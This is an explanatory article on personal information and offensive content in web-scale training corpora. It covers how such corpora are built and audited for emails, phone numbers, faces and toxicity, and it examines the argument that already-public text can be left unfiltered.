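# Personal information and offensive content in web-scale training corpora: whether to filter what is already public

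## What web-scale corpora are made of, and why they carry personal information and abuse

A web-scale corpus is a training collection copied from the public web, too large for people to read through. Developers use such corpora for pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a language or image model, when the model learns to predict text or match images to text. Most of the material comes from people who wrote or took photographs for other reasons. It includes shop pages, manuals, news reports and encyclopaedia articles, along with a great deal of ordinary conversation from forums, review sites and comment threads. The conversation is useful to developers as an example of unedited writing, but it also contains people's names, their illnesses, their quarrels with relatives and the insults they trade with strangers. Anyone with a browser could already read all this before developers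 copied it, so developers have to decide whether to remove it at all.

### From crawl to training run

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive whose software follows links across the web and stores the pages it reaches. According to *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text, anyone may use the archive for free and for any purpose, including commercial use. Common Crawl releases snapshots that record pages as they were when the software fetched them, including menus, adverts and page code.

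The builder starts with text extraction, in which a program strips headers, footers and adverts from each page and keeps the main body. This also removes some personal information, though that is not its purpose. It tends to remove a contact address in a site's footer but keeps a telephone number in a forum post, because the post is part of the body.

Deduplication comes next, because crawlers return to the same pages year after year and websites copy one another. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl snapshots of 2013 to 2024. Each document was given a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only when two texts are identical. Of 184.9 billion raw documents, 41.4 billion were unique. Removing documents from a list of blocked web addresses, which covered spam and adult sites, reduced this to 39.1 billion.

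Deduplication leaves personal information in a corpus because it keeps one copy of every page. Since the hash covers the whole document, two forum threads that end in the same signature, with the same name and telephone number, count as different documents and both stay. Many builders add MinHash, a looser method that finds documents that share most of their fragments. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report of a language model, describes a pipeline of this kind. MinHash would still keep both threads, because the shared signature is too small a part of each.

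Developers then filter the text, mostly for quality, checking whether it is in the right language, repeats itself, or makes sense. Some pipelines also screen for sensitive content or personal information. The JoyAI developers added a classifier for sensitive content, and they also score every document for safety, as well as for qualities such as factual accuracy and coherence. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another openly documented model, describes a pipeline that starts from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and removes personal information in a separate step. It reports that this step eliminates almost no documents, but that count would not include a page that stayed in after a telephone number was cut from it. Blocklists like CuraWeb's work on whole sites, so they remove a pornographic domain but miss even heavy abuse on a cooking forum.

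The text that remains is the corpus, which the builder may publish, keep private, or only describe publicly. The builder then trains a model on it, usually after mixing in other sources. The pretraining mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contained 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other material. The next training stage used 100 billion tokens.

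### What counts as personal information and as offensive content

Personally identifying information (PII) is anything that identifies a person, alone or combined with other data. Full names, email addresses, home addresses and bank account numbers are obvious examples. Identifying combinations are harder to spot. "I teach the cello", "I live on the island" and "my divorce came through in March" may each describe thousands of people but together identify one. Information about health, religion or sexual orientation does not usually identify anyone by itself, but it does the most harm when other details in the text reveal who the person is.

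Dataset builders do not all define PII the same way. Park, Han and colleagues (2021) took the list of PII for *KLUE*, a set of tests for Korean language models, from a Korean government agency's guideline and left out the names of public figures. Under that rule, a waiter's name in a restaurant review counts as PII but an actor's name in a film review does not. The exclusion makes sense for privacy law, and it also reduces the amount of PII found.

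Offensive content covers insults, slurs, threats, hate and sexually explicit material, but its boundaries also vary. Park and colleagues included sarcasm in their definition of hate speech. Microsoft Research (2025), in a list of questions for its researchers to consider about a dataset, groups "potentially offensive or illegal content" together and gives violent imagery, pornography, racist language and hate speech as examples. Toxicity is properly the score that a classifier gives to a text, though much of the technical literature uses the word for all of this material. A classifier can misjudge a joke between friends or a quotation in a history book.

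### Posts and the people who write them

People put personal details into forum posts because the posts are about their own lives. Someone asking for advice about a marriage, for example, has to describe it. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) gives an idea of how often this happens on r/AmItheAsshole, a large Reddit forum where users recount a conflict and ask strangers who was to blame. Posters there customarily give their gender and age in a short code such as "F29". The researchers searched 456,200 posts for both details, first with a text pattern and then with a language model. Both methods made mistakes. The pattern matched "I'm 24" as a man of 24, and the language model sometimes guessed details the poster hadn't stated. The researchers therefore kept only the posts on which the two methods agreed, which left 119,063,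 about one in four.

That rule was strict, so the true share is probably higher. The forum is also an extreme case, because its customs encourage disclosure. But people can disclose more sensitive details than age and gender. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) draws on Reddit users who announced in public posts that they had one of eight mental health conditions. Some of the people in the r/AmItheAsshole data were children, or said they were. The posts end in 2022, and the birth years that Hou and colleagues worked out run as late as 2012.

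One reason people write such things in public, according to earlier research cited in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), is that the platform is anonymous and what they say there has few consequences in the rest of their lives. This is true only as long as nobody connects the account to the person, and a username makes that connection easier because it links everything the account has written. Hou and colleagues relied on this link for the paper's main analysis. They took the age and gender of people who commented on other users' posts from posts that the same accounts had written at other times. This gave them an age and gender for the writers of 126,716 comments without using anything in the comments themselves. Anyone who has a corpus that preserves usernames can do the same with more sensitive details.

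A forum account can sometimes be traced easily to the person who owns it. Vera Nieto, Celona and Fernandez-Labrador (2022), in *Understanding Aesthetics with Language*, collected about 74,000 photographs and 220,000 comments from a Reddit forum for photo criticism. They warn that each item carries a user ID that leads directly to a public profile, and that posts and comments may link to the user's accounts on other social media. Messages on older forums and mailing lists often identify the writer directly, because a signature with a name, an employer and a telephone number is added automatically to each one.

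### Reviews, and people who never posted

Reviews often expose people who had no say in them, whereas a forum post mainly exposes its author, who chose to write it. A customer reviewing a restaurant, clinic or rented room will often name the waiter, dentist or landlord.

Park and colleagues made one of the few assessments that compare such sources. They needed Korean text that anyone could freely reuse, so they assembled 20 candidate collections, rated the "ethical risks" of each as low, medium or high, and built their tests from ten of them. Their notes on the ten distinguish personal information from abuse, and the following table shows a selection.

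| Source | Personal information | Abuse and related problems | Overall risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb reviews | Names of hosts and guests, addresses | Rare | Medium |
| NAVER film reviews | Little, since most reviews concern actors and directors | Offensive remarks about films, casts and directors | Medium |
| Wikitree, a news site built around social media | Names and addresses, as in other news | Sensational and biased articles, more than in other news sources | Medium |
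| Headlines and articles from other news outlets | Often names and addresses | Some bias on the part of journalists and editors | Low |
| Written requests to smart-home devices | Some names, mostly fictional | Largely kept out by the writing guidelines | Low |

Airbnb reviews and film reviews have the same rating for nearly opposite reasons. The Airbnb reviews are full of names and addresses but polite, which Park and colleagues attribute to the site's system of peer review, so a filter for slurs would remove almost nothing from them. The film reviews are rude, but the people they insult are mostly famous, so they contain little PII under the Korean definition and a filter for addresses would remove almost nothing. The news sources have a low rating even though, as Park and colleagues note, news articles often give names and addresses because they report on events in people's lives. This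 kind of overall rating evidently tracks abuse and general quality more closely than privacy, so a builder who relied on it would leave the names in.

These judgements come from manual inspection, not counts, and the reuse condition had already excluded most of the Korean web. The team left out the only one of the 20 candidates that received a high rating, a set of user reviews of entertainment news. A general crawl doesn't allow this kind of selection, so it collects both polite and vicious reviews, along with billions of other pages.

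### Comments and the limits of moderation

Comments can contain both personal information and abuse, because people use them to discuss third parties and often write them in anger. Posts in the r/AmItheAsshole study involve a third party almost by definition, since each describes a conflict. Of the 36,163 posts in the final analysis, 20,464 stated the gender and age of both the poster and the other person in the conflict. More than three quarters of the posts were about family or romance, so the other person was typically a partner, parent or sibling. In the example that Hou and colleagues print, a 29-year-old woman describes a dispute with her 28-year-old fiancé. Strangers then judge his behaviour, though he has written nothing himself and may not know that the thread exists.

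The poster can delete the story later, but that does not delete the replies. Hou and colleagues used a Reddit archive containing almost 37 million direct replies to posts, and they note that some of those posts may no longer be there.

Moderation removes some of the abuse, but how much depends on the site. Vera Nieto and colleagues used a photo forum with strict moderators, who approve every post, forbid sexist and racist comments, and threaten a permanent ban for lewd ones. A classifier still flagged just under 4% of the comments as probably offensive, and the researchers could not check by hand whether every post obeyed the rules. Some of those flags will be false alarms, but a forum without such moderators would presumably have more offensive comments. Crawlers can access the least moderated sites as easily as the others.

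A moderator may take down a threat or somebody's home address an hour after it appears. If a crawler copied the page within that hour, the snapshot will still contain the deleted text.

### The question that conferences ask

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist that authors complete with every paper. In NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021), authors had to state whether they had discussed if their data "contains personally identifiable information or offensive content". Vera Nieto and colleagues answered "yes" and pointed to an appendix that describes the risks from user IDs and gives the share of flagged comments. A "yes" means only that the authors discussed the matter, and the data may still contain such material.

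The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, adopted the idea and has kept it. In question B4 of the current *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, ACL Rolling Review asks authors whether they discussed the steps they took to check for "any information that names or uniquely identifies individual people or offensive content", and also "the steps taken to protect / anonymize it". This is more demanding than the NeurIPS question of 2021 because it covers how the authors checked. ACL Rolling Review suggests a script or a manual check of a sample as possible answers. It also acknowledges that offensive content is not always a fault, since people do swear and some research is about hate speech. Where readers could still find a speaker by searching for the text, it asks authors to discuss what harm might follow.

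None of the sixteen items in the 2026 NeurIPS checklist still mentions PII or offensive text by name. Authors must say whether their work follows the conference's code of ethics, whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose material they use, and, for scraped datasets, how they avoided releasing unsafe images. Under that code, datasets "should minimize the exposure of any personally identifiable information" unless the people concerned have given informed consent. The rule expressly covers publicly available data.

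Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submitted to that track must come with a machine-readable description of its limits, biases and intended uses. One field is for personal and sensitive information. In the instructions for the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, the online tool for filling in the description, NeurIPS tells authors to list what is present "whether it was collected intentionally or incidentally", from age and location to health and political beliefs. It adds that text written by users may contain personal disclosures even when nobody set out to collect identifiers, as is the case with web-scale corpora. The fields listed in the hosting guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) include none specifically for offensive content.

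These rules apply only to people who submit a paper, so a company that trains on a private crawl never has to fill in the forms. The forms also don't require anyone to remove anything. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote of the original checklist, in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that a "no" was not grounds for rejection and that reviewers should make sure authors are "rewarded, rather than punished, for being up front" about limitations. ACL Rolling Review also accepts a "no" that comes with a reason. The NeurIPS code does encourage removal, but the word "minimize" leaves dataset builders considerable discretion.

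### Filter, filter in part, or leave it in

The builder of a corpus can therefore try to filter out everything, filter some of it, or leave the material in and say so.

Pattern-based filters miss much of the information that identifies people because it has no standard format. Park and colleagues wrote patterns to catch email addresses, web addresses and user mentions, and discarded the sentences that contained them. The first name of an Airbnb host matches none of these patterns, and neither does a post about a 28-year-old fiancé. The team's annotators could also mark such sentences by hand, which is feasible for a benchmark with tens of thousands of examples per task but not for a web crawl.

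The K2-V2 and JoyAI pipelines use partial filtering, one with a step for personal information and the other with a classifier for sensitive content. The builder removes what software can practically find and accepts that the rest will go into training.

Vera Nieto and colleagues come close to the third course. They distribute post identifiers and a tool that fetches the content, with the flagged comments left in. They reported the flagged share, marked images containing nudity so that users can exclude them, and argued that nothing in the dataset is confidential because all of it is publicly available on Reddit. Builders of far larger corpora can make the same argument, but they can't honestly report what they left in unless they know what their corpora contain. Vera Nieto and colleagues found 74,000 posts too many to check, and a corpus such as CuraWeb is far larger, with 39.1 billion documents.

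## Finding out what a corpus contains

Auditors have to estimate what a web-scale corpus contains. They draw a random sample, or find a way to search the whole corpus, and run detectors that mark everything resembling an email address, a name or an insult. The raw count of hits can be more than four times too high, so auditors check some hits by hand, work out what share are right, and lower the count accordingly. They also state what the detectors will have missed, since the corrected count leaves it out.

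### Sampling and searching

A random sample is enough to measure anything common. If 2% of pages are sexually explicit, a sample of a million pages will contain about 20,000 explicit pages, and the estimate will be accurate to within about 0.03 percentage points. Rare material is harder to rule out. When a random sample of *n* pages contains no example of something, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a statistical rule of thumb for 95% confidence. If a sample of a million pages contains no examples, the corpus could therefore still contain three per million, which would be about 117,000 documents in a corpus the size of CuraWeb.

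A builder can make a whole corpus searchable by indexing it. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed about 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. An index lists the documents in which each word occurs, so a query doesn't have to scan the text. Most of their searches took a fraction of a second. With an index, a builder can check whether the corpus contains someone's home address when that person asks. An index is less useful for a general audit because it finds only what somebody thinks to search for.

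### How the detectors work

Email addresses and phone numbers have a regular format, so a program can find them with a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a string of text. The pattern for a North American phone number is three digits, perhaps in brackets, then three more, then four, with optional spaces, dots or hyphens between the groups. Searching for such a pattern takes little computation, even across billions of documents.

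A regular expression for phone numbers checks only the format, so it also matches other ten-digit numbers. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) therefore added rules that reject a match if a word such as "isbn", "patent" or "tracking" occurs in the 20 characters before it, if the area code does not exist, or if the number is an obvious placeholder such as 1234567890. Some false matches are hard to foresee. For example, 2147483647 appears often in code because it is the largest value that a common integer type can hold, and its first three digits are a Dallas area code.

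People's names have no fixed format, so finding them requires named-entity recognition, which uses a model trained on sentences where people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations. The model classifies each word by its context, so it can distinguish the person in "May rang the clinic" from the month in "we moved in May". Microsoft Presidio, a widely used detection tool, combines such a model with regular expressions for items like card numbers. Subramani and colleagues say that tools of this kind are slightly more accurate than regular expressions alone but far too slow for a pretraining corpus. Counts that cover a whole corpus therefore usually leave out names, although names are probably the most common identifying detail.

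A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. In the simplest kind, training gives each word a weight, which is high for words that occur mostly in toxic comments. The program adds up the weights of the words in a new text and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Larger models also use word order, but they produce the same kind of score. The auditor chooses a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also wrongly flags more harmless text.

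Many of these classifiers are designed for short comments, so auditors have to adapt them for web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) adapted Perspective, Google's toxicity scoring service. They split each page into 500-character pieces, took the highest score of any piece, and set the threshold at 0.4.

### Correcting the count for the Pile

Subramani and colleagues ran their patterns over the whole Pile, an open corpus of 22 sources, including web pages, academic papers and programming forums. They then checked 250 hits of each type by hand, spread across five kinds of source, to estimate how many of all the hits were real.

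| Type of information | Detections | Expected real items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 0.77 |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 0.57 |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 0.22 |
| The same, with the +1 country code | 172,326 | 28,987 | 0.17 |

The expected number of real items (third column) is the number of detections (second column) multiplied by the detector's precision, the share of its hits that are right. For email addresses, 16.4 million detections times 0.77 is about 12.6 million. The correction makes much more difference to phone numbers, since nearly four in five of the hits were not phone numbers. It changes the estimated ratio in the Pile from one phone number for every six IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet) to one for every sixteen.

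The corrected figures are approximate. With 250 checked hits, a precision of 0.22 has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the number of real phone numbers among the hits could be between roughly 210,000 and 345,000. Precision also varies between sources. Subramani and colleagues give an average of 0.3 for phone numbers, which is higher than either ratio in the table, presumably because the detector is least precise on the sources that produce most of its hits.

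An auditor who wants the total number of email addresses or phone numbers in the Pile also needs the detector's recall, which is the share of real cases it finds. The true total is the corrected count divided by the recall. The Pile contains about 14 million email addresses if the detector finds 90% of them, and about 25 million if it finds half. Subramani and colleagues measured only precision. To measure recall, people would have to read whole documents looking for items the software missed. The team thought this infeasible without a large pool of annotators, and hiring one would have exposed the personal information to more people.

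### How much detectors miss

Recall is easier to measure on a smaller collection. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 document images, tested four detectors against 1,773 documents that people had annotated. Presidio found 97% of the documents containing a US social security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. Social security numbers have a fixed format and should be among the easiest items to detect. The auditors recorded eleven types of sensitive information, and seven of them had no detector in any of the four tools. The tools that looked for addresses couldn't tell a person's home from an employer's office. In the end the auditors annotated the documents by hand.

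Results also depend on the kind of text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio on transcripts of mathematics lessons. The best version found 78% of the personal details, but about three quarters of Presidio's hits were wrong because it flagged numbers in the exercises as identifiers. Several large language models found a similar share with far fewer false alarms. However, the RVL-CDIP audit cites a study in which language models did worse than a simple pattern on social security numbers. Presidio is also already too slow to run over a whole corpus, and a language model would cost much more.

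Newer detectors are designed to combine the accuracy of a model with the speed of pattern matching. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares several of them at a fixed rate of false alarms, which is the fairest comparison because any detector can raise its recall by flagging more. The paper's own model had the highest recall in 10 of 14 comparisons that used the benchmarks' original labels, with false alarms limited to 0.25% on a collection of chatbot conversations. Even that limit is loose for web text, since 0.25% of CuraWeb's 39.1 billion documents is about 98 million.

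### Comparing one corpus with another

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, ran the same patterns over ten corpora, so their counts can be compared across corpora, unlike counts from separate audits. They checked up to 100 hits of each type in each corpus and corrected the counts as above. The table covers nine of the ten corpora, with precision in brackets. The last column divides each corpus's email count by the token total they report for it. Their published rates for C4, mC4-en and OSCAR seem to have been calculated with the three corpora's token totals mixed up.

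| Corpus | Contents | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses | Emails per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4-en | Common Crawl, lightly filtered | 201M (92%) | 4,068M (66%) | 97.9M (44%) | 74 |
| OSCAR | Common Crawl | 62.8M (100%) | 107M (91%) | 3.2M (43%) | 132 |
| C4 | Common Crawl, heavily filtered | 7.6M (99%) | 19.7M (92%) | 0.8M (56%) | 50 |
| OpenWebText | Web pages linked from Reddit | 0.36M (99%) | 0.53M (87%) | 0.07M (54%) | 47 |
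| RedPajama | Mixed | 35.2M (100%) | 70.3M (94%) | 1.1M (30%) | 34 |
| The Pile | Mixed | 19.9M (43%) | 38.0M (65%) | 4.1M (48%) | 70 |
| peS2o | Academic papers | 0.42M (97%) | 0.23M (31%) | 0 | 9 |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 0.64M (94%) | 1.0M (7%) | 0 | 21 |
| The Stack | Computer code | 4.3M (53%) | 45.5M (9%) | 4.5M (55%) | 3 |

About 90% of the same pattern's matches are correct on C4, but only about 10% are correct on computer code. Elazar and colleagues give examples of mistakes in which the phone pattern matched timestamps and property reference numbers, the IP pattern matched software versions such as 10.0.0.163, and the email pattern matched the name of a code package with an @ sign before its version number. A builder therefore can't apply a precision figure from one corpus to another. Some of the figures are also based on very few hits. For the tenth corpus, another set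 of academic papers, the precision for phone numbers is 100% because the sample contained only one hit, which was correct.

The Pile row is close to the later count by Subramani and colleagues for IP addresses (4.1 million against 4.4 million) and fairly close for email addresses (19.9 million against 12.6 million), but the two counts differ widely for phone numbers. Elazar and colleagues estimated that the Pile contains 38 million real phone numbers, 137 times the later figure of 278,332. Their pattern produced 46 times as many hits, and they judged three times as large a share of them to be correct. The later pattern ignores strings of more than ten digits and non-existent area codes, which presumably accounts for much of the drop in hits. The difference in precision is harder to explain. When Subramani and colleagues tested the older detector on the Pile, they found that almost none of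 its phone numbers were real, whereas Elazar and colleagues had accepted 65% of theirs. The two teams sampled differently, but a gap this wide suggests that they also disagreed about what a real phone number looks like. These studies therefore don't establish how many phone numbers the Pile contains, even to the nearest factor of ten.

Even an accurate count would not show how many people are at risk. Elazar and colleagues point out that government offices also have email addresses and phone numbers. They make no claim about how sensitive the items are, since that depends on the context.

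### An audit of images: CommonPool

Auditing images takes more work because a photographed passport or face contains no text for a pattern to match. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They used its official small version, a random 0.1% sample containing 12.8 million entries.

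Hong and colleagues used software to extract the text visible in images, then ran Presidio on that text and the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and 3.3 million images, and government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and 2,800 images. Many of these hits were false, often because Presidio had flagged a random string of digits or letters as an identity number or a bank account. The researchers therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to find candidates, and counted an item only after someone had looked at it.

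The images included credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. Some captions gave a child's full name and state of health. Another 142 entries linked a person's full name to their religion, race or sexual orientation, often because the picture came from a news article. Cameras can also record where a picture was taken in the image file, where most viewers would never see it. About 102,000 files had a location field, and in a subsample of 5,000 of these, 28.6% gave precise coordinates.

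Hong and colleagues counted résumés more systematically. They searched for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a working image. After discarding obvious fakes and everything that was not a legible résumé, they had 805. They then looked for each person online and kept only the 168 résumés that shared at least three details, such as a job title or a university, with a public profile or news story. Some of these also gave referees' contact details or children's birth dates.

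The sample is a thousandth of the collection, so 168 résumés in the sample scale up to about 168,000 in the collection. A count of rare items typically varies between random samples by about its square root, which here is 13, or 13,000 after scaling up. Hong and colleagues report a range of 136,000 to 200,000, which extends about two and a half times that error in each direction because they widened the usual 95% interval to allow for making several estimates at once. Their headline figure of at least 136,000 is the bottom of this range.

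Hong and colleagues also tested CommonPool's main privacy measure, face blurring. The curators had run a face detector called SCRFD over the images, and the download program blurs every face SCRFD found unless the user turns this off. The researchers ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and saw a real human face in 854. The rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, SCRFD missed real faces in about 109 million images in the full collection, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

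Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise. But many others were clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name. By the same arithmetic, about 6.7 million images in the full collection would show an unblurred face together with a name, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only 52 cases.

The ranges account only for sampling error, and other errors could be larger. Both estimates leave out many images. The résumé search used English keywords and excluded anyone without a public profile. The face test could not count faces that both detectors missed, and it left out pictures in which SCRFD blurred one person and overlooked another. On the other hand, the estimates are of images, and there are fewer people than images, since 20 of the 168 résumés were duplicated across hosting sites. The face estimate also covers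 all 12.8 billion entries, although about a fifth of the links in the sample no longer worked. Hong and colleagues give evidence that the collection contains passports and credit cards, but no total for either.

### Counting profanity and measuring toxicity

Whether a word is offensive depends on how someone uses it, so flagged words are harder to check than phone numbers. The 2020 paper on the Pile reports the percentage of words that a profanity checker flagged in the English text of each source. The percentage was lower in most of the sources, and in the Pile as a whole, than in the part taken from Common Crawl. The paper excludes other languages because the checker was made for English and flagged the German word "die", which means "the". It describes the results as only a proxy and also reports the test on whole sentences, which give the checker some context.

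Word counts are an unreliable measure of abuse, even in the right language. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched their German index for "halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your face". The top results included an entry from a translation site, a page of a joke encyclopaedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. A word count would include all of these as abuse and miss insults made entirely of ordinary words.

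Elazar and colleagues used a word list and a classifier on the same corpora, and their work shows how much the results of the two methods can differ. With the word list, they counted a document as toxic if it contained at least one listed word. With the classifier, they counted it as toxic if the classifier flagged at least one sentence.

| Corpus | Toxic by word list | Toxic by classifier | Median length in tokens |
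|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.01% | 5.75% | 227 |
| OpenWebText | 13.8% | 16.47% | 634 |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 17.0% | 9.56% | 4,582 |
| LAION-2B-en (captions) | 0.89% | 1.09% | 10 |

The word list flagged almost nothing in C4 because C4's builders had already used a similar list to remove pages. The classifier, which doesn't depend on particular words, still flagged more than one document in twenty. A builder who filters with a word list therefore needs a different method to check the result.

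The academic papers score highest on the word list, apparently mainly because they are long. Per token, they contain less than a third as many general offensive words as OpenWebText. A rule that flags a document for a single hit will flag long documents more often. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a hundred, it will flag about 10% of harmless documents with ten sentences and 87% of those with two hundred.

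Mendu and colleagues tried to separate abuse from discussion of it. They took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a more recent filtered corpus, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them by written instructions. A page was "toxic" if it promoted harm and "topical" if it only dealt with a harmful subject, such as a news report on a riot or a guide to suicide prevention.

| Corpus | All toxic pages | Toxic: hate and violence | Toxic: sexual | All topical pages |
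|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

The toxic total also includes health misinformation, drug dealing and advice on extreme dieting. Hate and sexual material, which are closer to what the conference checklists mean by offensive content, make up at most 2.4% of pages in Common Crawl, 0.8% in C4 and 1.2% in FineWeb. The filtered corpora have much less pornography than Common Crawl but no less hate. They also have two to three times as many topical pages, because quality filters remove shop pages and keep news and health articles. A word count could therefore make a corpus look more offensive after filtering, even though it contains less abuse.

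Estimates of hate speech vary far more than estimates of pornography. A 2021 study of Common Crawl, cited by Altemir Marinas and colleagues, found sexually explicit content on about 2% of pages and hate speech on 2 to 6%. Mendu and colleagues found a similar share of sexually explicit pages, but their figure for hate speech was at most a tenth as high. They say the earlier study relied on keywords, which would also catch pages that report on hate or argue against it.

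GPT-4o makes mistakes too. On 491 pages that two specialists had labelled, its toxic labels had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective. GPT-4o did worse on hate and violence, at 0.73 and 0.61, partly because it confused news reports of hateful statements with the statements themselves. These scores can't reliably correct the Common Crawl figure the way they could a count of email addresses, where multiplying 4.1% by 0.87 and dividing by 0.79 would give 4.5%, because Mendu and colleagues chose the 491 pages to cover every kind of harm, and up to a third were toxic. Nearly all pages on the open web are harmless, which gives a detector many more chances to flag a harmless page by mistake, though most of those pages are also easier to judge than the test pages. The real precision could be higher or lower than 0.87, and measuring it would require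 checking flagged pages from the three corpora, as Subramani and colleagues did with their hits from the Pile.

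## The argument that text already public can be left unfiltered

Many corpus builders justify leaving personal information and abuse in place with the prior-availability argument, the argument that anyone could already read the material. They usually give this argument only a sentence or two in a dataset's documentation, so the full version below combines points that different people have made.

### The argument in full

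1. Anyone with a browser could read the material before the builder copied it.
2. The builder answers only for the harm that the copy adds to whatever harm the original page was already doing.
3. One more copy adds little, because anyone who wants the information can still get it from the original page or from Common Crawl.
4. Filtering costs money and computing time, removes useful text, and can leave some kinds of people and speech underrepresented.
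5. If the added harm is smaller than these costs, the builder may leave the material in, provided the documentation tells users that it is there.

The argument is strongest for cases like a plumber's mobile number on the plumber's own website. The plumber wants strangers to have the number, and trade directories have probably copied it already, so another copy in a training corpus does no obvious harm. Filtering it out could damage the corpus, because a filter for phone numbers also deletes many other numbers by mistake.

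None of these steps requires that the person agreed to publication. Some builders make the separate claim that people mostly publish such things willingly. If somebody posts a stolen diary online, its writer did not publish it willingly, but a builder could still say that one more copy adds little harm.

### Who has made it

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers about its contents, collection and uses. They tested their questions by filling in datasheets for two well-known datasets made by other researchers, one of which consists of film reviews from an internet newsgroup, an early kind of discussion forum. They noted that the raw version contains names and email addresses, "but these are already public on the internet newsgroup". They judged the risk of harm to be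 minimal, partly for that reason and partly because the processed version omits the names and addresses. The raw version is still available, so the omission helps only when people use the processed version.

The second dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, contains 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people from online news stories, each labelled with the person's name. Gebru and colleagues gave prior publication as their only reason for seeing little risk: "There is minimal risk for harm: the data was already public." They answered their own question about sensitive data, such as racial origin, by saying that the dataset contains nothing confidential, since it all came from the news. But a picture can be sensitive without being confidential, and other researchers later had crowd workers label the age, gender and race of the people shown. The dataset's creators also had a new purpose for the photographs,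 developing face recognition, which a newspaper reader could not do with them. However, Gebru and colleagues gave these as trial answers in an appendix, not as a general defence of using public data.

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) deny causing "significantly increased harm", but only for five of the corpus's 22 sources. The text in these five was collected without complying with the host's terms of service, and its authors had no chance to consent. Gao and colleagues argue that the collections were already in wide circulation, that the team had processed the text, and that particular files are hard to pick out in the Pile. The point about circulation fits one of the five, the YouTube subtitles, badly, because the team made that collection itself with an unofficial tool and it had not been circulating beforehand.

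Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, apply the argument to the whole corpus. They were not aware of any confidential data in it, and they were sure they were not distributing any that was "previously inaccessible", because all of the corpus was already widely available online. The second claim is only about access, so it could be true even if the corpus contained many medical histories.

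A corpus released in 2024 contains the text of all Common Crawl pages from before 2023. Its builders accept that some of the content can probably be traced to particular people, but say that on most public sites people publish such information willingly and know that others will see it. They give no figures. They also held no formal ethics review, reasoning that everything in the corpus was already public.

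### The Pile's three tiers of availability

Gao and colleagues did not treat publication as consent. They checked each source in the Pile against three standards:

- **Public:** The material is free and readily available on the internet. This excludes anything behind a paywall, however easy the paywall is to bypass, and anything that is hard to obtain, for example because it is only on the dark web.
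- **Terms-compliant:** The builder obtained and used the material in a way known to be consistent with the host's terms of service.
- **Authorial consent:** The authors agreed to the use, or could not reasonably have assumed that nobody would use their work for purposes such as research. Gao and colleagues counted doubtful cases as lacking consent.

Grouping the sources by the standards they meet, and adding up their sizes before any repetition in training, gives the following shares.

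| Standards met | Sources | Share of the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12, including Wikipedia, medical papers and US court opinions | 36% |
| Public and terms-compliant | 5, including the Common Crawl pages, computer code and the Enron emails | 41% |
| Public only | 5, including two collections of books and the YouTube subtitles | 23% |

Nearly two thirds of the Pile lacks its authors' consent by the builders' own estimate, although all of it counts as public. Complying with a site's terms is a weak substitute for consent because, as Gao and colleagues point out, people typically don't read them. They also mention that platforms often shut out independent researchers while requiring users to accept private use of the same data, which is a reason not to treat the terms as decisive. This is a good argument for letting outsiders study public posts, but it has little bearing on whether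 they should keep the phone numbers in those posts.

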